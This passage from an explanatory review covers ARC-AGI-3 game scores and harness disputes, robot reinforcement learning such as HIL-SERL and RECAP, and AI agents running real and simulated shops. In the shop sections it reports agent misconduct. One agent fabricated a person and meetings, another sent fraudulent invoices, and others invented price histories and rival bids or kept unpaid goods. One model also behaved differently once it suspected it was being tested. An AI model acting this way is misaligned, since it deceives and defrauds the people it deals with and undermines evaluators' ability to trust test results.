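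ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness in its summary of the results, but the scoring rules suggest it was probably the Provider Adapter. A level that a model finishes in fewer moves than the baseline earns at least full marks. Even if Astra had earned nothing on the other 4% of levels, and those were all final levels, which carry the most weight, its total would have been about 92% or more. The Standard runs scored 62.7%, so the figure can't come from them unless ARC Prize excluded the levels Astra never finished when calculating the 96%.

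### What the earlier models got wrong

After the spring results, ARC Prize went through 160 games that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had played and read the reasoning the models wrote as they played. The Decoder reports that, most often, a model correctly identified what a single action did but couldn't combine such facts into an understanding of how the game worked. By its fourth move in the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had found the key that turns the bucket, and by its sixth it had found the key that pours paint, but it never used the two together to copy the picture. In another game, it had found the right way to turn and place pieces by move 23, but then it pursued the wrong target and began to track a progress bar that didn't exist.

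Across the runs, the models also mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong and other classics. GPT-5.5 saw what might be a paddle and bricks at the top of the screen in ls20, and played as if it were Breakout, in which a ball knocks out a wall of bricks. The game was really about combinations of keys. Breakout was a reasonable first guess, and previous knowledge misleads people too, as it did on some of the Virtual Tools levels. But the models kept making moves based on such guesses even when the game didn't behave as expected.

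### What a model could remember

OpenAI's researchers suspected that the harness caused part of the problem. According to OpenAI, the harness ARC Prize used for GPT-5.6 Sol discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One screen takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold about 40 screens at most. People need around 50 moves for the sixth level of vc33, a public game. A model that took as many moves could lose the record of how the level began before reaching the end.

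Bigio and Sanders kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from move to move and had the model summarise the record when it grew too long, instead of losing the start of it. With these two settings changed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

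The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so much of its apparent inability to learn from earlier moves was an inability to remember them, which matters a great deal when a model learns in context. But memory wasn't the whole problem. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3%, below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. Newer models did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol even when the harness discarded their reasoning. Astra, for example, scored 62.7%.

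Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. ARC Prize reports that with the Standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. The cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000, because a model that reasons more before each move needs fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, the score stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range of effort. Extra reasoning seems to help most when the model has to reconstruct what it had already worked out.

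### Writing the rules down

The models also changed in how they represented a game. ARC Prize noticed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into compact symbols, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the situation and plan its moves. A rule such as "this key pushes every red block two cells to the left" is much shorter than a screen of 4,096 cells, so it fits easily into notes. Such rules also let the model try out a series of moves before making any, as Allen and colleagues' program did in Virtual Tools, though Astra had to find each game's rules itself.

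ARC Prize's observation doesn't show how much the shorthand contributed, since Astra differs from earlier models in many other ways. Better evidence comes from a harness that makes older models work like this. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, introduced Schema, which takes a model through a fixed routine:

1. **Describe the scene.** The model decides which patches of colour are objects and which of their properties matter.
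2. **Write the rules.** It writes a program that predicts how each action will change those objects.
3. **Check them.** It runs the program against the record of moves so far and corrects it where the predictions fail.
4. **Plan.** It searches for a winning series of moves inside the program, then makes those moves in the real game and goes back to the rules if something unexpected happens.

This resembles the 2021 Atari-style program, except that a general language model now identifies the objects and writes the code. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% on ARC Prize's own harness. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99%.

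There are several reasons to discount these figures. Zeng and colleagues reported them without verification by ARC Prize, and the public games are easier than the others and available for anyone to tune a system to. The team also replayed every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score, an option that first-time players don't have. Even so, lucky replays alone are unlikely to explain an increase as large as 13% to 95%. The increase suggests that by July some models could already find the rules of a new game if something prompted them to write those rules down and test them. Astra seems to be new in that it wrote down and tested the rules without being told to.

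### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize used such a plain harness because it wants to know how a system copes with a kind of problem that nobody prepared it for, and a harness can contain a lot of its designers' understanding of the games. Before the launch, it paid researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that the help didn't carry over to games the designers hadn't seen. To show how little a public score can mean, it also released a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players.

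Using one plain harness for all models also makes it easier to compare those from different companies. The models get no extra tools, only the same short instruction that they are playing a game and should try to win.

OpenAI replied that a harness is never neutral. Its models are trained to keep their private reasoning throughout a long task, and they also keep it in OpenAI's products. A test that removes this reasoning puts the models in a condition they weren't trained for and that ordinary users never encounter. The two settings contain no hints about the games, so the Duke result isn't evidence against them.

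Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder quotes him as saying that general settings are fair if the developer didn't create them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He saw a possible parity problem when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable as long as they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

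The dispute also led to some careless comparisons. In July, news coverage presented OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol as a win over Opus 5's 30.2%, although the first score comes from the public games and the second from the harder semi-private ones. On the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, so the choice of games alone can nearly double a score.

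The Standard harness has the advantage of treating all companies the same when ranking them. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because it carries a model's reasoning forward, much as people at the testing centre remember their thoughts between key presses. However, outsiders can't read that reasoning. The foundation also concedes that a company's model may be using its own hidden tools with either harness.

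The gap between Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% matters less for the comparison with people than its size suggests. If the average tester really scores about 48% on the public games, the average on the harder semi-private set is probably no higher. Even Astra's 62.7% would then be better than a typical person's score, although people who finish the games would still score higher than that.

### How far the result reaches

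ARC-AGI-3 scores count moves but not thinking. The people at the testing centre had about 20 minutes and earned $5 for each game they solved, with no reward for saving moves, so it made sense for them to press keys to see what happened. A model can reason for as long as its budget allows before making a move. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $20 for each game they tried. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, which is strong evidence that it learns a lot from each observation, but doesn't show that it learns faster or more cheaply than people do.

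Previous training may also account for some of the rise. A developer can produce thousands of similar games and train a model on them, and the foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the correct colour code for those puzzles although nobody had given it one. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are a partial safeguard because they work differently from the public ones. Outsiders can't easily tell how much training on similar games helped any particular model. Many of the human testers have probably spent years playing video games, so they have had practice too.

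The games are also unusually easy to learn from. Nothing moves until the player does, so there is no penalty for deciding slowly. The same moves from the same starting point give the same result, so a player needs only one trial to learn what an action does there, whereas the commuter needed hundreds of drives to compare two roads. A new level appears as soon as the player wins the old one, so the player knows immediately that they have won.

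Mistakes are also easy to recover from. In games with an undo button, a player can sometimes reverse a bad move with just one more move. In ls20 the player has three lives, and the people in the study could restart a level whenever they liked.

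## Robots that practise on real objects

A robot practising on real objects can't simply restart after a failure. If it drops a cable, the next trial can't begin until someone picks the cable up or the robot runs a reset routine that someone wrote for it. Early robot learning relied on large numbers of trials. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, notes that a system called QT-Opt learned to pick things up from more than 580,000 real grasps. At ten seconds per grasp, one arm working nonstop would take over two months to make that many.

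*WCM* (2026) trained a real robot arm by reinforcement learning, and put limits on the arm's hardware because practice runs risk damaging the arm or its motors. It also used methods that can reuse old attempts, since new ones were hard to get.

More recent systems need only hundreds of attempts, mainly because people help the robot before and during practice. This help makes the systems more practical, but it also obscures how much the robot learned by trial and error.

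### Taking over the controls

Luo, Xu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed HIL-SERL, a method by which a robot learns one task at a time, such as pushing a memory card into its slot on a computer's motherboard. They described it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which *Science Robotics* published in 2025.

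People begin by defining success. An operator steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that can be pushed and twisted in any direction, and collects about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. The researchers use these examples to train a classifier, a program that uses the camera images to output a reward of 1 for "done" or 0 for "not done". The classifiers are generally right more than 95% of the time, and the researchers collect extra examples when one makes mistakes. If a classifier labelled a half-inserted card as "done", the robot would get the reward for stopping halfway.

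The operator then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, and the robot starts to practise. It chooses a movement ten times a second. The operator watches and takes over if the robot gets stuck or is heading for a position it can't recover from. The operator steps in often at first and less as the robot improves.

The system keeps the demonstrations and corrections in one store and everything from the practice session, including the corrections, in another. Each update draws half its examples from each store, so a few human movements have a large influence. Short, specific corrections worked best. When operators kept taking over for long stretches and finishing the job themselves, the robot came to overestimate its chances of success, presumably because being rescued repeatedly from bad positions made those positions look promising.

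A robot trained only by imitation treats each correction as the right answer. HIL-SERL instead learns to estimate how well each movement will turn out and shifts its policy towards movements with higher estimates, so it can abandon a human movement when something else works better. It also favours faster success, because later rewards are discounted. On the memory card task, the HIL-SERL robot took 4.8 seconds on average and the imitation robot took 8.3 seconds. With that task's discount of 0.97 per step, a success after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.97⁴⁸ ≈ 0.23 at the start of the attempt, and a success after 8.3 seconds is worth 0.97⁸³ ≈ 0.08.

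### From half the time to every time

Luo and colleagues tested most skills 100 times each. These are some of the results:

| Task | Hours of practice | Success, imitation only | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation → HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 → 4.8 |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 → 6.7 |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 → 4.2 |
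| Fit a car dashboard panel (two arms) | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 → 8.8 |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 → 7.2 |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | not reported |

Across all the tasks, imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time. The comparison is mostly fair, because the imitation robot usually had the same number of practice episodes as the HIL-SERL robot and a comparable number of corrections. The exceptions were the pan and the Jenga tower, where a person can't easily step in halfway. For these, the imitation robot learned from demonstrations instead, 200 for the pan and 50 for the Jenga tower.

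The memory card took 32,000 steps of practice, or about 53 minutes of movement. An attempt lasts at most ten seconds, so the robot made at least 320 of them. It succeeded in all 100 trials, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The starting positions varied by only about 4 centimetres and 6 degrees. Luo and colleagues say they didn't test the method in less orderly surroundings. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for not explicitly dealing with changes in how a scene looks.

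The team also tested the robot with less human help. With no demonstrations and no corrections, it scored 0% on all three tasks they tried. This is expected when the reward comes only at the end, because random movements almost never insert a memory card correctly. Every attempt then scores zero, and the robot can't tell which attempts were better. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot succeeded every time at flipping the object, 48% of the time with the memory card and never with the dashboard.

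Practice nevertheless taught the robot things that imitation did not. When the dashboard panel jammed, the robot quickly lifted both arms, broke contact and approached again. When a researcher forced a gripper open mid-task, the robot grasped the object again and carried on. Operators may have shown it some of these moves when correcting it, but the imitation robot had similar help and was much less reliable.

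### Marking each second as better or worse

These tasks take seconds. Making an espresso takes longer, and an early mistake may ruin it. *π∗0.6* (2025), a post by Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for robots, gives an example. A robot that picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at the wrong angle will struggle to lock it into the machine later. To prevent that failure, the robot needs to change how it grasps the portafilter at the start.

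The technical paper *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company handles this credit-assignment problem. The model takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. It first trains on tens of thousands of hours of data, mostly of people demonstrating tasks with many kinds of robot. It then practises a particular task using a method called RECAP.

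People judge whether each attempt succeeded. The robot receives a reward of −1 for every step it takes, except the last, which earns 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. In a successful attempt, the remaining rewards add up to minus the number of steps left. A second, smaller network, the value function, learns to predict the total remaining reward from the images and the instruction. In effect, it estimates how far the robot is from finishing.

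RECAP then scores each movement by what happened to this estimate over the next 50 steps, or about a second:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value function estimates that the robot is 3,000 steps from a finished espresso, so V(now) is −3,000. If the estimate falls to 2,900 after 50 more steps, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50, because the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the portafilter slips and the estimate rises to 3,100 instead, the advantage is −50 − 3,100 + 3,000 = −150. This is the prediction error from the drive home, measured over 50 steps and with the sign reversed. A bad grasp can now count against the robot immediately, provided that the value function has been trained on enough attempts to predict the results of such grasps.

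Amin and colleagues usually set the cut-off between "better" and "worse" so that about 40% of the data from new attempts counts as better, rather than setting it at zero. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they chose 10% because the robot already folded reliably and mainly needed to get faster. Human corrections always count as better, whatever the value function predicts.

Finally, the model trains on all of its attempts, good and bad, with the word "positive" or "negative" added to its input for each movement. When the model is used after training, its input always includes "positive". An older approach discards most of the poor attempts or gives them little weight. Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with one such method on the T-shirt task, using the same practice data, and RECAP completed far more folds per hour.

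### Laundry, boxes and coffee

Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, so a robot could improve by failing less or by working faster. They compared the robot after practice with the same robot after demonstrations alone:

| Task | Practice | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up by 50%; success above 90% after the first round |
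| Assembling boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled |
| Making a double espresso | 414 unaided attempts and 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 unaided attempts and 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |

The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence of learning from practice, because nobody corrected the robot. With the boxes, throughput fell after the first 960 attempts and rose well above its starting point only after the second round, so a team that stopped after the first round would have concluded that practice did harm.

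In another experiment, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of practice, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text says that it learned this without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear whether the robot learned to avoid the mistake on its own.

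The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight and had another robot assemble boxes that a factory used for packaging. These are the company's own results. *RePO-VLA* (2026) used an open-source reproduction of RECAP for comparison, reporting that no official code or trained model was available when the paper was submitted. Outsiders can check the Berkeley method more easily. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, ran a public version of HIL-SERL on a different arm as a baseline for a newer technique.

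### Fifteen minutes of movement in two hours

RECAP collects a large batch of attempts and then retrains the whole model. Physical Intelligence's follow-up, *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026), is closer to HIL-SERL. The large model stays fixed and supplies a compact summary of the scene, along with a proposed movement. A much smaller network learns to adjust that movement, updating hundreds of times a second as the robot practises. The practice focuses on the part of the job where precision matters most, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw 3 millimetres wide.

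The company tried this on four tasks and reports that the most precise stages became up to three times faster. To plug in an Ethernet cable, the robot took a median of 228 steps before practice and 66 afterwards. People steering the robot by remote control took 146, and half of the trained robot's trials were faster than any human demonstration in the data. Learning this took 15 minutes of robot movement in a two-hour session, with the rest of the time spent on resets and other overheads.

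### Practising in a simulator

A simulator removes most of that overhead, because it can reset a scene instantly and run many copies at once. But the robot learns the simulator's physics, including its errors.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, trained a walking policy for a four-legged robot called ANYmal in simulation, then ran it on the real robot. When the simulator assumed ideal motors, the real robot couldn't take a step without falling, probably because real motors respond with a delay. The team then recorded a small amount of data on how the real motors behaved, trained a small network to imitate them and built it into the simulator. The policy trained in this improved simulator worked on the real robot, which ran faster than it had with any earlier controller. All the walking practice was simulated, but it was useful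 only because of the data from the real motors.

Correcting a simulator like this is harder when the errors come from the objects rather than the robot. A timing belt bends unpredictably as two arms stretch it over its pulleys. Luo and colleagues call the motion of the Jenga whip intractably complex because the whip bends at high speed and pushes against the air. On a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, two Physical Intelligence researchers argued more generally that reinforcement learning for robots needs experience from the physical world.

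### How fast people learn with their hands

Luo told The Robot Report that he tried the Jenga task himself with a whip in his hand and never succeeded, but he is only one person and the number of tries isn't stated. The Ethernet figures are better evidence, though they compare the robot with people who were controlling its arms. Someone using their own fingers can feel the plug meet the socket and would surely be quicker.

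Crossman's *A theory of the acquisition of speed-skill* (1959) compared cigar factory workers with different amounts of experience and found that they kept getting faster for about two years, or roughly three million cigars. By then, the machine they worked with was setting the pace. People can evidently spend far longer refining a movement than the Berkeley robot's hour or two. But the workers could make a usable cigar long before their speed levelled off, and the robots needed help with this early stage of getting a new task to work at all. The operators at Berkeley had to be able to do the tasks by remote control before they could demonstrate them.

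### What the robots found out for themselves

In both of the main systems, people supplied much of what the robot needed in order to learn:

| | HIL-SERL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Examples beforehand | 20–30 demonstrations of the task | Tens of thousands of hours across many tasks, then demonstrations of the task itself |
| Help during practice | Corrections on most tasks | Corrections on most tasks |
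| Definition of success | A classifier trained on examples that people collected | People judged each attempt |
| Resets | By hand, or with a scripted movement | By hand |
| Gained from practice | Reliability, speed, recovery from slips | Speed, fewer failures |

People also did most of the planning. To have the robot build an IKEA shelf, Luo and colleagues divided the job into three parts, trained a separate policy for each and scripted the movements between them. The robot assembled the whole shelf in all ten trials, compared with one in ten when it was trained by imitation. It learned by trial and error how to fit each panel, but the researchers had already decided that the side panels go on before the top.

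RECAP has a similar limit. Amin and colleagues describe its exploration as largely greedy, meaning that the robot mostly does what already looks best and finds new solutions through chance variation or when a person steps in. They consider this reasonable when demonstrations have already given the robot a decent method. A robot that practises this way will probably get better at folding a shirt the way it was shown, but is unlikely to discover a completely different method.

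### Judging a task it hasn't practised

A value function that worked on unfamiliar tasks would let a robot tell whether it was making progress before anyone had labelled hundreds of attempts. HIL-SERL instead learns its estimates from scratch for each task, and Luo and colleagues suggest training a more general value function in advance as a next step.

RECAP's value function is broader because it takes the instruction as input as well as the images, so a single network can cover many tasks. Amin and colleagues show its estimates falling when a robot makes a mistake and rising when it makes progress, on jobs including hanging a towel, attaching a hook and making espresso. But they report no test on a kind of task missing from its training data. They also train it further on attempts at a particular task before using it to improve the robot at that task, and again after every round of practice.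 This is partly because it predicts how long the job will take based on how people and earlier versions of the robot have performed, and those predictions go out of date as the robot improves.

Other groups are trying to give the value function more information. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), which builds on RECAP, uses a world model that also estimates value. In principle, this could help when a robot faces something new, because many tasks share the same physics even when their goals differ.

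In the company's most striking demonstration of generality, its robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home that was new to it, working for more than two hours without interruption. This is good evidence that the robot's movements carry over to new clothes and rooms. But RECAP uses the value function only during training, so the robot folded the laundry without it, and the demonstration doesn't show whether the value function carries over too.

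## AI agents running a shop

It takes seconds to tell whether a robot arm has pushed a cable into its clip, but a shopkeeper may need weeks to tell whether a price or a new product was a good idea. The shopkeeper sees every sale, but sales also depend on the weather, the season and who walks past. Customers also haggle, joke and sometimes cheat, so the shopkeeper has to decide which feedback to take seriously.

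Since 2025, AI companies have let language-model agents run real and simulated small businesses. The agents now do much better in simulation and somewhat better in reality. But people have kept replacing the models, rewriting their instructions and giving them better tools, so it is hard to tell what any agent learned from its own sales.

### A fridge in an office

Anthropic ran a shop called Project Vend with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small fridge and some baskets of goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

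Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, the office chat system. It could search the web and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. The staff also acted as the wholesalers, without telling Claudius. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so it kept notes on things like its cash balance. Nobody trained the model on its sales, so any learning had to happen in context.

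The shop lost money. Its funds fell most steeply after an employee asked, half-jokingly, for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal. Other employees wanted cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost, then bought a large batch for more than it was charging. It also ignored easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

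Feedback sometimes changed what Claudius did. After an employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual goods, it announced a service for them. Another employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up nearly all of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a third employee pointed out that staff could get the same drink for free from the fridge next to the shop.

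An agent that learns from its notes also needs them to be true. At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer. Its notes soon recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this.

### What the second phase changed

A second report under the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the months up to December. Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, rewrote its instructions and opened more machines, including in New York and London. Weeks in which the business lost money became rare. Anthropic's account of the other changes is mixed:

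| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A rule to research the price and delivery time before answering a request | Higher prices, longer waits and more realistic promises; among the most useful changes |
| Better records, including what each item had cost | Fewer ways to sell at a loss by accident |
| A second agent as chief executive, "Seymour Cash" | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |
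| A third agent for T-shirts and other branded goods, "Clothius" | Many profitable products, while Claudius concentrated on food and drink |

The chief executive was supposed to stop Claudius from being too generous. It refused more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the business may have started making money despite the chief executive. Because the two agents ran on the same underlying model, they shared many of the same weaknesses, which made the chief executive less useful as a check on Claudius.

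The new procedures didn't prepare the agents for requests nobody had foreseen. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

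Anthropic also notes that its staff had grown tired of pressing for deals, which would have raised profits even if Claudius had stayed the same. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal were new to pressing an AI agent for deals. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent running their newsroom's vending machine started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

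### A boutique with human staff

Anthropic has published two phases of Project Vend. Andon Labs went on to larger businesses, and Fortune (2026) describes AI-run shops and cafés where a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing and customers.

The best-known shop run by an AI agent is Andon Market, a boutique that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders of Andon Labs, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose the stock and décor and hired the staff. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people helped with the lease and permits. Andon Labs guaranteed the workers' pay. Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to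 find someone at the last minute.

Soon after the shop opened, Luna forecast a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this unlikely. They were right, as the shop was down $62,000 after about four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which cites the New York Times. Four months' rent alone is $30,000, so a human owner might well have lost money in the same premises.

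Luna's handling of its staff is clearer evidence of a failure to learn. It approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. A closed shop was a clear sign that this policy was failing, but Luna didn't change it. Employees also arrived late 27 times, and each time Luna replied with some version of "no worries".

### Three days to make a sale

Shorter tests have asked agents to think of a business as well as run it. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models started five real online businesses each. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the rules: each business had $1,000, no human help and 77 hours from its launch on 30 November. The agents couldn't send unsolicited messages, and had to offer something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money:

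| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The ranking was based on profit, so Astra came first by selling nothing and spending little, even though a business needs sales to succeed. The 15 businesses made only 12 sales in total, which gave the agents almost nothing to learn from. A shop with no sales after three days may have a bad product, or a good one that few people have seen.

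Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a looser test. Seven models each got $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then invoiced strangers a total of $12,431 for work it had never done. The agent had given up a failed plan and tried another, as a trial-and-error learner should, but the new plan was fraud. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.

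### A simulated year

A simulator can run a year of trading in far less time than a real shop, without sending a false invoice to a real customer. Before putting Claudius in charge of a real vending machine, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated one. In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's spot. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. The run ends after a simulated year, or earlier if the model fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance.

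A year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs averages five or six runs for each model. These are some of the results as of late September 2026, including those in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
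| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |

There is little data on how well people do at this task. In the original test, described in Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), one person played for five hours and finished with $844 in cash and stock. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about $2,200. For the second version, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's balance. Andon Labs didn't get that estimate by measuring a group of players. One person's result and an estimate for a strong strategy don't show how an ordinary shopkeeper would compare with the models.

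Runs of the first version often broke down partway through. dvmblog (2026), a personal blog, describes models that misread delivery dates, acted as if goods had arrived when they hadn't, and then got stuck in loops. One tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. These breakdowns weren't simply a result of the model running out of memory. In the second version, the weaker models more often trust the wrong people or pay too much. Futurism reports that GPT-5.1 paid one supplier before settling what it was ordering, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. The best models keep working steadily all year and get good prices by haggling or finding another supplier.

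### From the simulation to a real shop

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the one human player in the first simulation, but its successor, Sonnet 3.7, then lost money running a shop in Anthropic's office under the name Claudius. The models differ, but one would expect this contrast from how the simulation works. A program calculates how many cans the machine sells from factors such as the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week, so an agent that has found a good price can largely rely on it. Claudius's customers changed their behaviour in response to what it did. When one of them talked it into a discount, the others found out that this was possible.

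Andon Labs used its experience with real machines to make the second version harder, adding dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Petersson now wants to turn the records of real shops into repeatable tests (Petersson, 2026, *Vending-Bench*, conference talk). That should help, though a simulation can only contain tricks that its designers have already seen or thought of. Real customers can look for new ones, as Anthropic's staff did when they came up with onion futures.

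Some of the simulated profit may also depend on behaviour that would backfire in a real business. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories to get better terms from suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made up rival bids. A real supplier who noticed might stop delivering or sue.

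A model may also recognise that it is in a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about the test, including that every product had a built-in sensitivity to price. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and suspected that the other traders were fake. It placed small orders, so it never got wholesale prices, and it came 12th. Yet the same model made 11 of the 12 sales in the three-day test with real customers. Eleven sales are too few to prove that it is a good seller, but its rank in the simulation didn't predict them.

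### Who did the learning?

Anthropic's staff used trial and error, with Claudius as the plan under test. They tried a set-up, watched it lose money, worked out why and changed it. For example, Claudius had the chance to learn from the tungsten cubes that it should check prices before quoting them, but people wrote that rule into its instructions. Anthropic compares such procedures to a company's institutional memory, which keeps new employees from repeating old mistakes. But an employee can avoid a mistake by following a checklist without having learned anything from the mistake.

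Claudius may also have learned something on its own, since it kept notes and had months of sales to review. The published results can't show whether it did, because the model, the tools, the instructions, the other agents and the customers all changed over the same period. It also isn't always clear which daily decisions are made by an agent and which by its makers. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, responds to a reader who asked for logs that separate human decisions from AI ones. According to the post, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day without human input and consults its "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is uncertain. A record of Luna's conversations with the Board would be useful evidence.

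An experiment could separate the two effects by varying them independently. Suppose a company ran many similar shops, gave half of them the original tools and instructions and the other half the improved ones, and in half of each group wiped the agent's notes every week. With invented figures, the average monthly profits might look like this:

| | Notes wiped every week | Notes kept |
|---|---|---|
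| Original tools and instructions | −$200 | −$150 |
| Improved tools and instructions | $300 | $400 |

Here the redesigned tools are worth $500 a month to an agent with no memory, while an agent's own experience is worth $50 a month with the old tools and $100 with the new ones. For a fair comparison, the company would have to use the same model in every shop and assign the shops at random, so that the agents with notes didn't also get the easier customers. Mirtaheri and colleagues made a similar comparison on software tasks by testing a model with and without access to its past attempts.

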